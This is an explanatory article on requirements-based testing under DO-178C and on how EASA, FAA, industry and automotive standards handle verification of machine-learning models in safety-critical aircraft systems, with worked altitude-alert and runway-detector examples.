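# Requirements-based testing and verification of machine-learning models in aircraft and other safety-critical systems

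## Requirements-based testing and where learned models depart from it

In requirements-based testing, engineers derive every software test from a written requirement, a statement of what the software must do, and then show that every requirement has a test. The inputs and expected result of each test come from the requirement, never from the code. Aviation authorities in the United States and Europe rely on this method when they approve software for civil aircraft.

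Requirements-based testing fits machine-learning models badly, because nobody writes out a model's behaviour step by step. Instead, a training algorithm sets the model's parameters from a large collection of examples. Aircraft makers want these models for tasks that ordinary programming handles poorly, such as recognising a runway in haze, so engineers and authorities have had to work out how much of requirements-based testing still applies.

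### Verification, validation and assurance levels

Requirements-based testing is part of verification, in which safety engineers check that they have built a system according to its specification. In validation, they check that the system is fit for its safety purpose. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) uses the terms this way. An altitude alert that sounds at a deviation of 300 feet, as specified, passes verification even if pilots needed the warning at 200 feet, and only validation can catch that mistake.

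Software needs more verification when its failure could do more harm. For airborne software the main reference is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE publish jointly (in Europe as ED-12C). The first edition dates from 1982 and the current one from 2011. A safety assessment of the wider aircraft system assigns the software an assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure would have no effect on safety. Developers must meet more objectives at higher levels and none at level E.

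### The chain from requirement to test

In development under DO-178C, systems engineers allocate some of their requirements to software. Software engineers refine these into high-level requirements, which describe the software's behaviour from outside, and then into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write source code from them directly. A compiler turns the source code into the executable code that runs on the aircraft. At each step the engineers record trace links in both directions. An assessor can follow the links down to check that no requirement went missing, and up to check that each piece of code has a reason to exist. DO-178C uses the term "derived requirements" for those that arise only during development and have no parent requirement. Developers must report these to the safety assessors, who have not seen them before.

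DO-178C gives few reasons for its objectives, so Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the argument behind it in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). At level D, the argument has two main premises: the high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements, and the executable code satisfies the high-level requirements. Both are necessary, because code can meet its high-level requirements and still fail to do its job if those requirements misstate what the system needs. In *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, Holloway points out that the software developer has to demonstrate only correctness, because a separate safety process is assumed to have supplied every requirement that safety depends on. If that process missed a requirement, correct software could still be unsafe.

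A test case in DO-178C consists of inputs, execution conditions and expected results. The glossary lists exercising a particular program path as one possible purpose of a test case, and some in the industry worried that this might permit tests written from the code. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the two standards bodies, rejected that reading in *FTP1042 Test Case Definition* (2022) and stated that test cases should come from the software requirements at every level from A to D.

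### An altitude alert, tested

One example of the method is testing an alert that warns the crew when the aircraft strays from the altitude they selected. The requirements and figures are illustrative.

- R1: While the altitude reading is valid, the software shall turn the alert on if the reading differs from the selected altitude by more than 300 feet, and off otherwise.
- R2: If the reading is below −1,000 feet or above 50,000 feet, the software shall treat it as invalid, turn the alert off and set a fault flag. Otherwise it shall clear the flag.

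No one can test every combination of reading and selected altitude, so testers divide the inputs into equivalence classes, which are sets of inputs where testing one member is as good as testing any other. DO-178C directs testers to use valid classes and their boundary values for normal-range tests, and invalid values for robustness tests. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a comparison of the current edition with the previous one, notes that some developers had mistaken robustness tests for additions to the requirements-based ones. The current edition requires robustness tests to be based on requirements too, as they are here on R2.

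With a selected altitude of 10,000 feet and readings in whole feet, nine tests follow.

| Altitude reading (feet) | Expected result | Requirement | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,100 | Alert off, no fault | R1, R2 | Normal range, inside the band |
| 9,700 and 10,300 | Alert off, no fault | R1, R2 | Normal range, last values inside the band |
| 9,699 and 10,301 | Alert on, no fault | R1, R2 | Normal range, first values outside the band |
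| −1,000 and 50,000 | Alert on, no fault | R1, R2 | Normal range, last valid readings |
| −1,001 and 50,001 | Alert off, fault | R2 | Robustness, invalid readings |

Suppose the programmer has written this:

```
if reading < -1000 or reading > 50000 then
    alert := off;  fault := on;
else
    fault := off;
    if abs(reading - selected) > 300 then alert := on;
    else alert := off;  end if;
    if gear_down and reading < 2500 then alert := off;  end if;
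end if;
```

The software passes all nine tests. Because R1 and R2 do not involve the landing gear, the testers left it up throughout and never triggered the last condition, which silences the alert below 2,500 feet when the gear is down. The programmer may have wanted to spare the crew a nuisance during landing. But if a crew told to hold 3,000 feet sank below it with the gear down, the alert would start at 2,699 feet and stop below 2,500 feet, while the aircraft was still descending.

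The second step of the method, structural coverage analysis, exposes the addition. Engineers measure which parts of the code the requirements-based tests have executed, and here the final `alert := off` never ran. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) gives the standard interpretation of such a gap, which is that a requirement is missing or the code has behaviour that nobody specified. If the engineers want the silent zone, they write a derived requirement, send it to the safety assessors and derive a test from it. If they do not, they delete the line. They may not write a test from the code to fill the gap. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), written by NASA, FAA and industry engineers for the previous edition, explains that a tester who works from the code tends to take its actual output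 as the expected result, and will never notice a requirement that the programmer forgot to implement.

Running every statement once is a weak standard, as the first line of the example shows. A test at −1,001 feet makes the combined condition true and a test at 10,100 feet makes it false, so together they achieve decision coverage, which requires the decision to go both ways. Yet both tests would also pass if the programmer had left out the upper limit. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) closes this gap by requiring evidence that each condition can change the outcome on its own. The test at 50,001 feet provides that evidence for the upper limit. A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, compared with 2ⁿ to cover every combination. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a survey of level A software from five airborne units that found two expressions with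 36 or more conditions. Testing every combination of 36 conditions would take about 22 years at 100 tests a second.

The demand for coverage grows with the assurance level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Requirements the tests must cover | Structural coverage the tests must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | High-level and low-level | MC/DC, as well as decisions and statements |
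| B | Hazardous | High-level and low-level | Decisions and statements |
| C | Major | High-level and low-level | Statements |
| D | Minor | High-level | None |
| E | No safety effect | None | None |

These thresholds rest partly on committee judgement. Holloway found that the official rationale for statement coverage at level C is essentially that the committee deemed it satisfactory, and that MC/DC was a compromise between exploring all logic fully and what developers could afford. Structural coverage analysis still serves a clear purpose in DO-178C, because requirements-based tests can show that intended functions work but are poor at revealing unintended ones.

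It can do so because, in hand-written code, behaviour that a programmer adds beyond the requirements usually has its own piece of code, such as a branch, which a coverage tool can identify. If the programmer had instead mistyped 300 as 310, only the boundary tests, not coverage, would have caught the error.

### How a learned model comes about

In supervised learning, people collect examples of the inputs a model will receive and label each one with the right answer. For a model that finds runways, the examples might be camera images with the runway's corners marked. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the outputs come close to the labels. Most of the models discussed here are deep neural networks, which pass the input through many layers of simple arithmetic. Developers freeze the weights before the aircraft flies, so the model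 does not keep learning in service.

Developers divide the examples into three sets. The algorithm adjusts the weights using the training data set. Developers use the validation data set to compare candidate models and settings, and "validation" here does not mean checking that they are building the right system. Engineers use the test data set only for verification. The sets are kept separate because a model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, and if developers pick the best of fifty candidates using one data set, the winner's score on that set will partly reflect luck.

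The aircraft carries an inference model, which engineers produce by converting and optimising the trained model from the development environment for the target hardware. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer warn in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the move from powerful training computers to small avionics processors can introduce subtle discrepancies. A test result for the trained model therefore applies to the inference model only if someone shows that the conversion preserved the behaviour.

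A model also needs supporting software, for instance to resize the camera image before it reaches the network. Aviation engineers call one or more models, together with the data processing they need, an ML constituent, and treat it as a single unit for assurance. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of a draft standard for machine learning in aviation, gives this definition.

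The operational domain (OD) is the set of conditions under which the whole system is meant to operate, such as daylight approaches to paved runways. The operational design domain (ODD) refines the OD for the ML constituent by specifying parameters, their ranges and the dependencies between them. In this example, the parameters include distance from the runway, sun angle and visibility, and one dependency is that haze reduces the maximum distance at which a runway appears in the image.

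### Where the chain breaks

The aviation industry's common account of the gap between machine learning and existing standards goes back to SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which EUROCAE published as ER-022 and which engineers usually call the Statement of Concerns. In it, a joint committee of the two bodies assessed whether existing software, hardware and system standards were compatible with machine learning. An industry research project called AFE 87 had already reported on these concerns in May 2020. The committee has since contrasted conventional engineering, which starts from knowledge that people write down as requirements and models, with machine learning, which starts from data. It also notes that people design conventional software so that others can understand and audit it, and that its source code traces to functional requirements, neither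 of which is true of a trained model.

In a recent account of the problem, Bezzecchi and colleagues start with the requirements. Conventional software has its intended behaviour written in "shall" statements, whereas much of a learned model's intended behaviour emerges from training. A written requirement for a runway detector can specify how close the reported corners must be to the true ones, but no one can write down what a runway looks like in terms of pixels, so the labelled images have to convey it. The National Academies call the training examples the specification of a learned component, and add that this specification will always be incomplete because nobody can collect data for every possible input. Developers have to assume that the model interpolates sensibly between the examples. This undermines the step from correctness to safety that Holloway identified in DO-178C, because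 if part of the intent exists only in the data, a model can satisfy every written requirement and still not do everything that safety depends on.

Trace links between requirements and implementation also fail for a trained network. In the altitude alert, an assessor can trace the number 300 to the requirement it came from, but training a network adjusts all the weights together, and a single weight generally contributes to many outputs. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, assume that mapping weights to particular functions is practically impossible, and conclude that a trained model cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives. They also consider treating the weights as a "parameter data item", DO-178C's term for configuration tables and databases that developers may keep apart from the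 code and verify separately. A file of weights looks much like such a table, but the developer would have to verify all the behaviour that results from its contents, which is feasible for a short table but not for a large network.

Structural coverage fails in an odder way, because the numbers come out perfect. The program that runs a neural network is short. It loops over the layers, multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the products and, in many designs, replaces negative sums with zero. A single image sends the program through every one of these statements. It also produces many sums above zero and many below, so the one decision in the loop goes both ways, and since that decision has a single condition, even MC/DC is complete. Dmitriev and colleagues quote an earlier experiment in which one randomly chosen input reached 100% code coverage, and Bezzecchi and colleagues make the same point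 about a single test case. The same program loaded with random weights, which could not find a runway at all, would normally earn the same score. All the behaviour that matters is in the weights, and the coverage tool does not measure them. (Researchers have proposed counting active neurons instead of lines of code.)

Learned models can also behave in unintended ways, but coverage tools no longer reveal it. The National Academies describe a classifier for telling bears from dogs that had come to rely on snow in the background as critical evidence of a bear. Like the landing-gear line in the altitude alert, this rule was something nobody asked for, and tests on typical pictures would not reveal it. A coverage tool could point to the landing-gear line because it never ran, but the snow rule has no line of its own. It is spread across the same weights used to recognise fur and ears, and every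 image exercises them.

### What still works

Everything that fails here involves the inside of the model, but engineers can run a requirements-based test in the strict sense without knowing what any weight does. They need an input, an expected result and a way to compare the actual output with it, all of which they can supply for a runway detector. A normal-range test might present an image from within the ODD and compare the reported corners with the true ones. A robustness test might present the black frame of a failed camera, for which a requirement could specify the output "no runway". If the weights are frozen and the hardware and software are controlled, engineers can also repeat a test and expect the same answer.

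Dmitriev and colleagues examined whether a developer could meet the existing level D objectives with a supervised model that does not learn in service. They kept the high-level requirements as ordinary text and treated the trained network as the low-level requirements, reasoning that a network consists of simple arithmetic from which a programmer can write code directly. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements or structural coverage, so the difficulties with weights and coverage did not arise. Normal-range and robustness tests against the high-level requirements still applied. They concluded that a developer can meet every level D objective with standard methods.

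The result is useful but does not solve the coverage problem, which is absent at level D only because DO-178C does not require the check there. At level C, the next level up, tests must also cover the low-level requirements. In this scheme the network itself serves as those requirements, and Dmitriev and colleagues accept that no one can demonstrate such coverage for a model that people cannot read.

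In behavioural testing of a learned model, it is also harder to justify letting one test stand for many inputs. In the altitude alert, a reading of 10,100 feet could stand for the whole band from 9,700 to 10,300 because the code handles every reading in that band the same way. Cantone (2020), in *Equivalence Class Testing*, a US Navy report on what DO-178C means by the term, suggests as an intuitive rule that two inputs belong to the same class if they drive the program along the same path. This rule is useless for a network. If the programmer has written the network as pure arithmetic, all images follow one path and a single test would do for all of them. If every comparison with zero counts as a fork, there are more paths than anyone could test. Testers can still group images by distance or sunlight, but they have no guarantee that the model treats the images in a group alike. Bezzecchi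 and colleagues expect a model to respond consistently to similar inputs, and on typical data it mostly will, but the National Academies point out that small deliberate changes to an image, or stickers on a real object, can fool a vision model.

So a single passed test supports a much narrower conclusion than it did for the alert, and engineers need many tests, spread over the ODD, to estimate how often the model errs. The National Academies say that, because formal proof does not scale to large networks, testing has to cover the operational domain, estimate error rates, and uncover learned shortcuts like the snow. Only the first of these has a counterpart in the altitude alert's test table, whose nine pass-or-fail tests cover the range of readings. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term learning assurance for the planned activities that give confidence that developers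 have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. These activities cover the data as well as the model, since a mislabelled runway in the training images can do the same damage as a wrong number in a written requirement.

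## What regulators and standards require

A company that wants to use a machine-learning model in an aircraft still has to satisfy DO-178C for the ordinary software around it. The FAA and EASA formally accept this standard, which is not itself law, as a way to comply with their rules, so a developer who meets its objectives can expect them to accept the software. No document yet has that status for the model itself. The closest is EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, which breaks learning assurance down into numbered objectives. The latest final version is Issue 02, from March 2024.

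EASA calls these a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, so they are not binding on their own. They become binding one project at a time. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA draws on them for special conditions and Certification Review Items, which set out what one applicant (the company seeking approval) must show for one product. Until then, the "should" in each objective is a strong indication of what EASA will ask for.

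### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from system requirements to code, then up the right side, testing at each level against that level's requirements. EASA places two such Vs side by side to form a W.

In the first V, developers produce the trained model. They capture the requirements for the ML constituent, define its ODD and set data quality requirements (DQRs), such as how accurate the labels must be. They then prepare the data, choose a type of model and a training method, and train the model. On the upward arm, they check the trained model against its requirements and measure its performance on the test data set. In the second V, they convert and optimise the model for the target hardware. On the upward arm, they verify the inference model, integrate it into the ML constituent and check the constituent in the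 complete system.

The middle peak of the W, where developers verify the trained model, has no counterpart in the ordinary V. If developers tested only the finished constituent, they would struggle to tell whether a problem came from training or from converting the trained model into the inference model. Verifying the trained model first gives them results to compare the inference model against.

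EASA draws a dotted line across its W-shaped development process. System engineers keep their existing requirements-based methods above the line, but EASA accepts that learning, below it, needs different ones. Developers will also repeat parts of the process, because they may have to return to the data or the training after a poor test result. EASA warns that this repetition may invalidate the test data set, in which case developers need a new, independent one.

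### The five objectives on requirements-based verification

In EASA's codes, LM stands for learning management, IMP for implementation and DA for development assurance.

| Objective | Wording in Issue 02 | Evidence EASA expects |
|---|---|---|
| LM-10 | "The applicant should perform requirements-based verification of the trained model behaviour" | Tests against the requirements on the learning process, and against those constituent requirements that the trained model can show by itself |
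| IMP-11 | "requirements-based verification of the inference model behaviour", once the model is part of the ML constituent | Tests against the implementation requirements and everything allocated to the constituent |
| LM-16 | "The applicant should confirm that the trained model verification activities are complete" | Correct procedures and results, explained discrepancies, full coverage of requirements, and coverage of the ODD |
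| IMP-12 | The same confirmation for the ML constituent | As for LM-16, without the item on stability |
| DA-10 | "Each of the captured AI/ML constituent requirements should be verified" | Verification in the complete system, with existing system-level methods |

EASA recommends requirements-based testing for the trained model (LM-10) but calls it necessary for the integrated inference model (IMP-11). For the inference model, it also asks for at least two test environments. In one, the constituent runs on its target hardware. In the other, it is integrated into its subsystem, with representative connections to the equipment around it, including the sensors that feed it. For a runway detector, playing stored images into the flight computer would not be enough, because the second environment needs a representative connection to the camera. EASA exempts a company from LM-10, but not from IMP-11,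 if the company buys a model that the supplier has already built and verified for a target platform.

Both objectives require an analysis showing that the applicant has covered every requirement. For LM-10, the applicant must use test cases. For IMP-11, the applicant may use verification cases, which include analyses and proofs as well as tests that run the model. Relying on test cases is a problem for LM-10 because the learning-process requirements include the choice of model family and loss function (the formula that scores the model's errors during training). Running the finished model cannot show that developers used the loss function they specified. A review of the training records could, and applicants would do well to agree with EASA early on using one.

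DA-10 is worded differently in two places. The body of the paper applies it to every requirement captured for the constituent, while the summary table applies it only to system or subsystem requirements allocated to the constituent. Derived requirements have no parent requirement, so the first wording covers them but the second arguably does not. For example, developers might find during training that the model detects runways that aren't there when the lens is wet, and add a requirement to reject such images. The safer reading is that they must verify this requirement too.

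LM-16 and IMP-12 belong to a step that EASA calls "verification of verification". Developers using DO-178C already have to confirm that their test procedures and results are correct, that they have explained discrepancies and that the tests cover the requirements. They must then measure structural coverage, which is nearly meaningless for a network. EASA instead asks applicants to evaluate performance over all pairs of ODD parameters, such as distance and sun angle. Applicants must also check across the whole ODD that the trained model is stable, meaning that small disturbances such as sensor noise do not upset its output. EASA says verification of verification supports confidence that the model has no unintended behaviour. This support is weaker than what structural coverage provides for code, because even tests that cover every pair of ODD parameters reveal a learned shortcut only if one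 of them happens to trigger it.

Perhaps for this reason, EASA also asks for some tests that do not come from the requirements. Under another objective, LM-13, applicants test robustness in adverse conditions and are asked to include "adversarial" cases that might upset the constituent. An assessor used to DO-178C should therefore expect some robustness tests of a learned model to have no parent requirement, and should not treat the missing trace link as an error. If one of these tests exposes unacceptable behaviour, the developers can write a requirement for it.

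### Limits by assurance level

The assurance level determines whether each EASA objective is mandatory, mandatory with independence, or left to the applicant's discretion. For now, EASA does not accept ML constituents that contain items at level A or B. It says that there is little operating experience with the guidance and that accepted methods are lacking for some of the harder objectives at the highest levels. For unsupervised learning, in which the training examples have no labels, it accepts only level D.

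In conventional systems, engineers can sometimes assign a component a lower assurance level because an independent component backs it up. EASA does not allow this for items inside an ML constituent, so an applicant cannot use a backup to lower a model from level B to level C. A runway detector whose failure could be hazardous therefore cannot be approved under Issue 02, even if it performs well in tests.

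The "Level 1 & 2" in the paper's title refers to a separate scale of how much authority a system has. A Level 1 system assists a person who makes the decisions. A Level 2 system can act by itself while a person oversees it and can override it. A Level 3 system, which Issue 02 leaves for later, has full authority. EASA notes that even a Level 1 system can be safety-critical, so a label such as "advisory" does not determine how much testing a model needs.

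Air traffic control uses other assurance scales, and the limits look inconsistent. EASA's table of objectives puts aircraft level C in the same column as the ground-system levels AL 3 and SWAL 2, but EASA accepts level C and excludes the other two. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the draft industry standard ARP6983/ED-324 covers systems up to and including these three levels, so a ground system at AL 3 or SWAL 2 could fall within the standard and still be too critical for EASA.

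### Drafts and proposed rules

EASA is preparing two texts that could replace Issue 02. Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, dated 10 November 2025, is the more important legally. EASA presents it as a response to the EU's AI Act, whose Article 108 links the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation law. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes its scope as data-driven systems that assist people or team up with them. The specifications are generic. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add them to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

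The three-month consultation ended in February 2026, but the proposal has not yet become a rule. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still described it as a proposal and reported no outcome. EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, name Issue 02 as its basis. Working on the Issue 02 objectives is therefore a reasonable way to prepare for the rule, although EASA may change their wording and numbering.

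The other text is Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA released on 3 June 2026. It extends the guidance to Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and symbolic AI, which reasons from knowledge that people have written down. EASA took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026) and still listed the document as a proposal on 5 December. One suggested change would loosen the limits on assurance levels. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, a system shown to make operations safer overall could qualify for a one-level reduction, but never where a failure could be catastrophic. Issue 02 remains the text to work from until EASA adopts a new one, but applicants on long projects should compare each objective with both drafts before deciding how to comply.

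ARP6983/ED-324 is the document most likely to do for learned models what DO-178C does for ordinary software. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE aimed to publish it in June 2026. They missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which covers the European half of the joint committee, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027. SAE's first ballot alone produced about 1,800 comments for the committee to settle.

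As drafted in August 2025, the standard covers models that learn offline from labelled examples and do not adapt in service. Developers may not use it if the safety assessment calls for anything above level C. Its verification process is requirements-based in a broad sense, with developers checking the data sets, the descriptions of data processing and the trained model against the requirements specified for each. Developers must also show that the implemented model keeps the performance of the trained one. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that developers can judge this only after integration, not by checking pieces of software or hardware separately. IMP-11 has the same emphasis.

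### Issue papers or standards first

The FAA has no counterpart to EASA's list of objectives. It asks applicants to use existing certification processes where they are adequate and resolves other questions through issue papers. In these, the agency and the applicant record a new certification question and agree how to answer it. The FAA prefers to start with narrow functions of low criticality and with models that stay fixed in service. This approach has produced an approved means of compliance for a level D function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots.

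A good argument for the FAA's caution is that an authority that writes general rules before seeing real projects may demand evidence nobody knows how to produce. EASA concedes that it lacks accepted methods for some of its own objectives. The authority and the applicant can learn what is feasible from a low-risk project, with little danger if they misjudge something. But an agreement about a small advisory network may be of little use for a detector that works on camera images, and the next applicant may not know what the last one agreed. Bezzecchi and colleagues therefore want authorities to publish more detailed issue papers on common uses.

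Under EASA's route, applicants learn earlier what is expected of them. This matters more for machine learning than for ordinary software, because a company that learns late that its test data were not independent enough may have to collect images again. A common list also makes it easier to treat applicants alike. The two routes differ less in practice, because EASA still handles current applications project by project and the FAA takes part in developing ARP6983/ED-324.

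The FAA worries that ARP6983/ED-324 relies too much on evidence about the development process and too little on evidence about the deployed model. It has described six characteristics to industry: precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to small input changes, and completeness of the data. It expects applicants to turn these into requirements for each system, then show that the deployed system meets them. This is effectively requirements-based verification, and it avoids the risk of approving a poor model just because its developers followed a good process.

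Process evidence is still necessary, because a measured error rate is unreliable if the labels are wrong or the test images resemble the training images too closely. The FAA's definitions also leave a gap, because they define unintended behaviour as the model's output for inputs outside the ODD. A shortcut like the snow rule can mislead a model on ordinary inputs inside the ODD. It would have to be detected as a higher expected error, which the tests might not reveal if their images share the same bias.

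Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, warn that applicants who need both US and EU approval may have to do the certification work twice, at a cost that could keep machine learning out of aircraft. Their employers would bear this cost, but the concern is reasonable. They recommend that both authorities adopt ARP6983/ED-324 once it is published and accept each other's findings under the existing US–EU safety agreement. For now, a developer can reduce the duplication by writing measurable requirements for the deployed model and testing the model against them, since both authorities want that evidence.

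### Cars, spacecraft and safety cases

Carmakers have more finished standards than aircraft makers, but those standards rely less on requirements-based testing. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as when a camera system works as designed but misses a pedestrian. Developers test known hazardous scenarios against acceptance criteria, much as aviation testers would. They must also search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for example through road driving and simulation, and they cannot derive those tests from requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for AI. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI system, set requirements for its data, verify the system against them and assemble an assurance argument. It is a publicly available specification, a step below a full ISO standard. Neither document is law, and government approval has lagged behind. According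 to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules, a proposal discussed at the UN's vehicle-regulation forum in March 2025 noted that approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing AI development.

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) has a machine-learning handbook for European spacecraft, but it is only guidance. The general ECSS software standard, ECSS-E-ST-40C, which customers impose by contract, requires suppliers to test software against the software's technical specification. ECSS calls this validation, though aviation engineers would call it verification.

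AMLAS, a method from the University of York, has no regulatory force of its own, though the ARP6983/ED-324 committee drew on it. Developers using it write safety requirements for the model and verify that it meets them with data withheld from the team that trained it. They must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the evidence is sufficient. Holloway and Graydon had to reconstruct this kind of reasoning for DO-178C. Requiring developers to supply it suits a field where nobody has agreed how many tests are enough. The drawback is that an assessor must judge each argument on its merits instead of checking it against a fixed list.

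The table gives the position on 5 December 2026.

| Document | Status | Scope | Testing duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C / ED-12C | Accepted by the FAA and EASA | Airborne software, levels A to D | Requirements-based tests, with structural coverage from level C up |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Final guidance; firm only through project documents | Supervised learning up to level C, unsupervised at level D | LM-10, IMP-11, LM-16, IMP-12 and DA-10 |
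| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft; comments closed in August 2026 | Adds Level 3 systems and further AI techniques | None while a draft |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rule; consultation closed in February 2026 | Data-driven AI that assists people or teams up with them | None until adopted |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft; publication due 31 December 2026 | Offline supervised learning up to level C | Verify data and model against requirements; show that implementation preserves performance |
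| FAA issue papers | Agreed case by case | The product or function concerned | Set for each project; evidence from the deployed system |
| ISO 21448 | Published standard, voluntary unless a rule or contract calls for it | Hazards in road vehicles that arise without a fault | Test known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published specification, voluntary | AI in road vehicles | Verify the AI system against its safety requirements |
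| ECSS machine-learning handbook | Published guidance | Machine learning in space systems | None of its own; contracts impose the software standard |
| AMLAS | Published method, voluntary | Learned components of autonomous systems | Verify safety requirements on separate data and argue that the evidence is enough |

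## Writing requirements that a learned model can be tested against

Before training a runway detector, developers can write down where it has to work, what it has to report, how large its errors may be and how often they may occur. EASA wants applicants to record safety, information security, functional, operational and interface requirements for an ML constituent, as well as other non-functional requirements such as scalability. It also wants a separate set of requirements for the data. Most of these requirements start from the wider system, because safety assessors cannot judge the harm from a wrong output without knowing how the aircraft and its crew use that output.

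### The landing display and its safety requirement

One example is a notional display that helps pilots line up with a runway. All its figures are illustrative. A camera in the aircraft's nose films the approach, and a learned detector marks the runway's four corners in each image. Ordinary software uses the corners to work out where the aircraft is relative to the runway, and the display shows the pilots which way to correct. The guidance is advisory, so the pilots still fly the approach by their usual instruments. A separate monitor compares the computed position with one from satellite navigation and a runway database, and blanks the display if the two positions disagree.

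The safety assessors decide that misleading guidance would be no worse than major, which puts the detector at level C, the highest that EASA accepts. They then set a safety requirement that the system give misleading guidance on at most 1 in 100,000 approaches.

The detector can also fail by not finding a runway that is there. The pilots then lose a display they can do without, so this failure does not count towards the limit. Separating the two failures is important because one model's errors can differ widely in severity. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) assessed a system that identifies devices plugged into an aircraft's computers, such as LED lights, from their electrical behaviour. Mistaking one LED colour for another had no safety effect, but treating some other device as an LED could start a fire, which they classed as catastrophic. A single accuracy figure would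 count both errors equally. The landing display still needs a looser limit on missed runways, because a detector that never reported a runway would never mislead the pilots but would be useless.

### Allocating a failure rate to the detector

Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that aviation engineers have so far set numerical failure limits only for hardware. Software gets an assurance level instead, because rigorous development is supposed to find its errors before it flies. A learned model will be wrong on some inputs however carefully it is developed, so Pai expects authorities to require a numerical limit as well as an assurance level. Existing guidance does not explain how to derive a requirement for the model from the system's limit.

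For the landing display, the sum is short. Pilots see misleading guidance only if the detector makes an error and the monitor misses it. The monitor misses 1% of detector errors, which leaves the detector an allowance of 1 error in 1,000 approaches:

misleading guidance = detector errors × share the monitor misses

1 in 100,000 = 1 in 1,000 × 1 in 100

This assumes that the monitor works as well on the approaches where the detector fails as it does elsewhere. The assumption is plausible because a camera and a satellite receiver have little in common, but it can fail where steep terrain both clutters the image and blocks satellite signals. Suppose a fifth of the detector's errors happen at mountain airports, and the monitor misses 20% of those errors and 1% of the rest. It then misses 4.8% overall, so pilots see misleading guidance on 4.8 in 100,000 approaches, almost five times the limit.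 To meet the limit, the detector could make only about 1 error in 4,800 approaches. If the monitor missed every error, pilots would see misleading guidance at a hundred times the limit, as they would with the detector alone.

EASA therefore suggests checking that supposedly independent items have uncorrelated errors. This is hard with a good detector, because measuring a monitor's 1% miss rate takes hundreds of detector errors, and each error takes about 1,000 approaches to collect. Engineers can feed the monitor artificial errors, but these may not resemble the real ones.

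The sum also leaves out some corrections. In EASA's nine-step example method, developers add a margin to the model's performance requirements because a model usually does somewhat worse on new inputs than on its training data. They also work out how the software that processes the model's output changes the failure rate, and look for parts of the ODD where errors concentrate. If the margin is too large to be practical, they constrain the training further or change the system's architecture. EASA admits that relating machine-learning probabilities to those of a safety assessment is still a challenge.

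### Why "detect the runway" is not testable

The requirement "detect the runway" becomes testable once it states the conditions, the output, the error measure, the permitted failure rate and the unit of exposure. Without these details, two test engineers could reach opposite verdicts on the same detector. One might test it at noon and accept a box drawn around the runway, while the other tests it at dusk in the rain and expects the four corners. They could also disagree about how far off a corner may be, how many errors are too many, and whether to count errors per image or per approach.

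*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) almost fully defines the output and error measure of a similar detector. The detector's first stage draws a box around the runway, and an acceptable box contains the whole runway with a margin of "x pixels" on each side. Without a number for x, a tester cannot reject a box for being too large.

The landing display's limit is 8 pixels between each reported corner and the true one. The equivalent error in metres depends on the camera and the distance to the runway. If the image is 4,000 pixels wide and covers 60°, 8 pixels span about 0.12°, which is 12 metres at 3 nautical miles and 2 metres at half a nautical mile. A fixed pixel limit therefore allows the least error in metres close to the runway, where the pilots need the most precision.

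Someone also has to justify the 8-pixel limit. One way is to use a perception contract, as *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) does because learned perception modules have no specification of their own. For each true state of the system, the contract gives a set containing every output the module may return. For the landing display, that set would contain all corner positions within 8 pixels of the true ones. Engineers would then have to show that the position software gives acceptable guidance for every output in the set, which they can do without looking inside the model. If some of those outputs lead to bad guidance, the 8-pixel limit is too loose.

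The unit of exposure, such as a flight, a sign or an image, is easy to overlook and can change the required failure rate by orders of magnitude. Pai derives requirements for a system that warns taxiing pilots of No Entry signs. Under the safety assessment, the system's learned component may miss signs at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign because an aircraft passes two signs on an average flight. The component examines 12 images of each sign, and its software confirms the sign if enough of them contain a detection.

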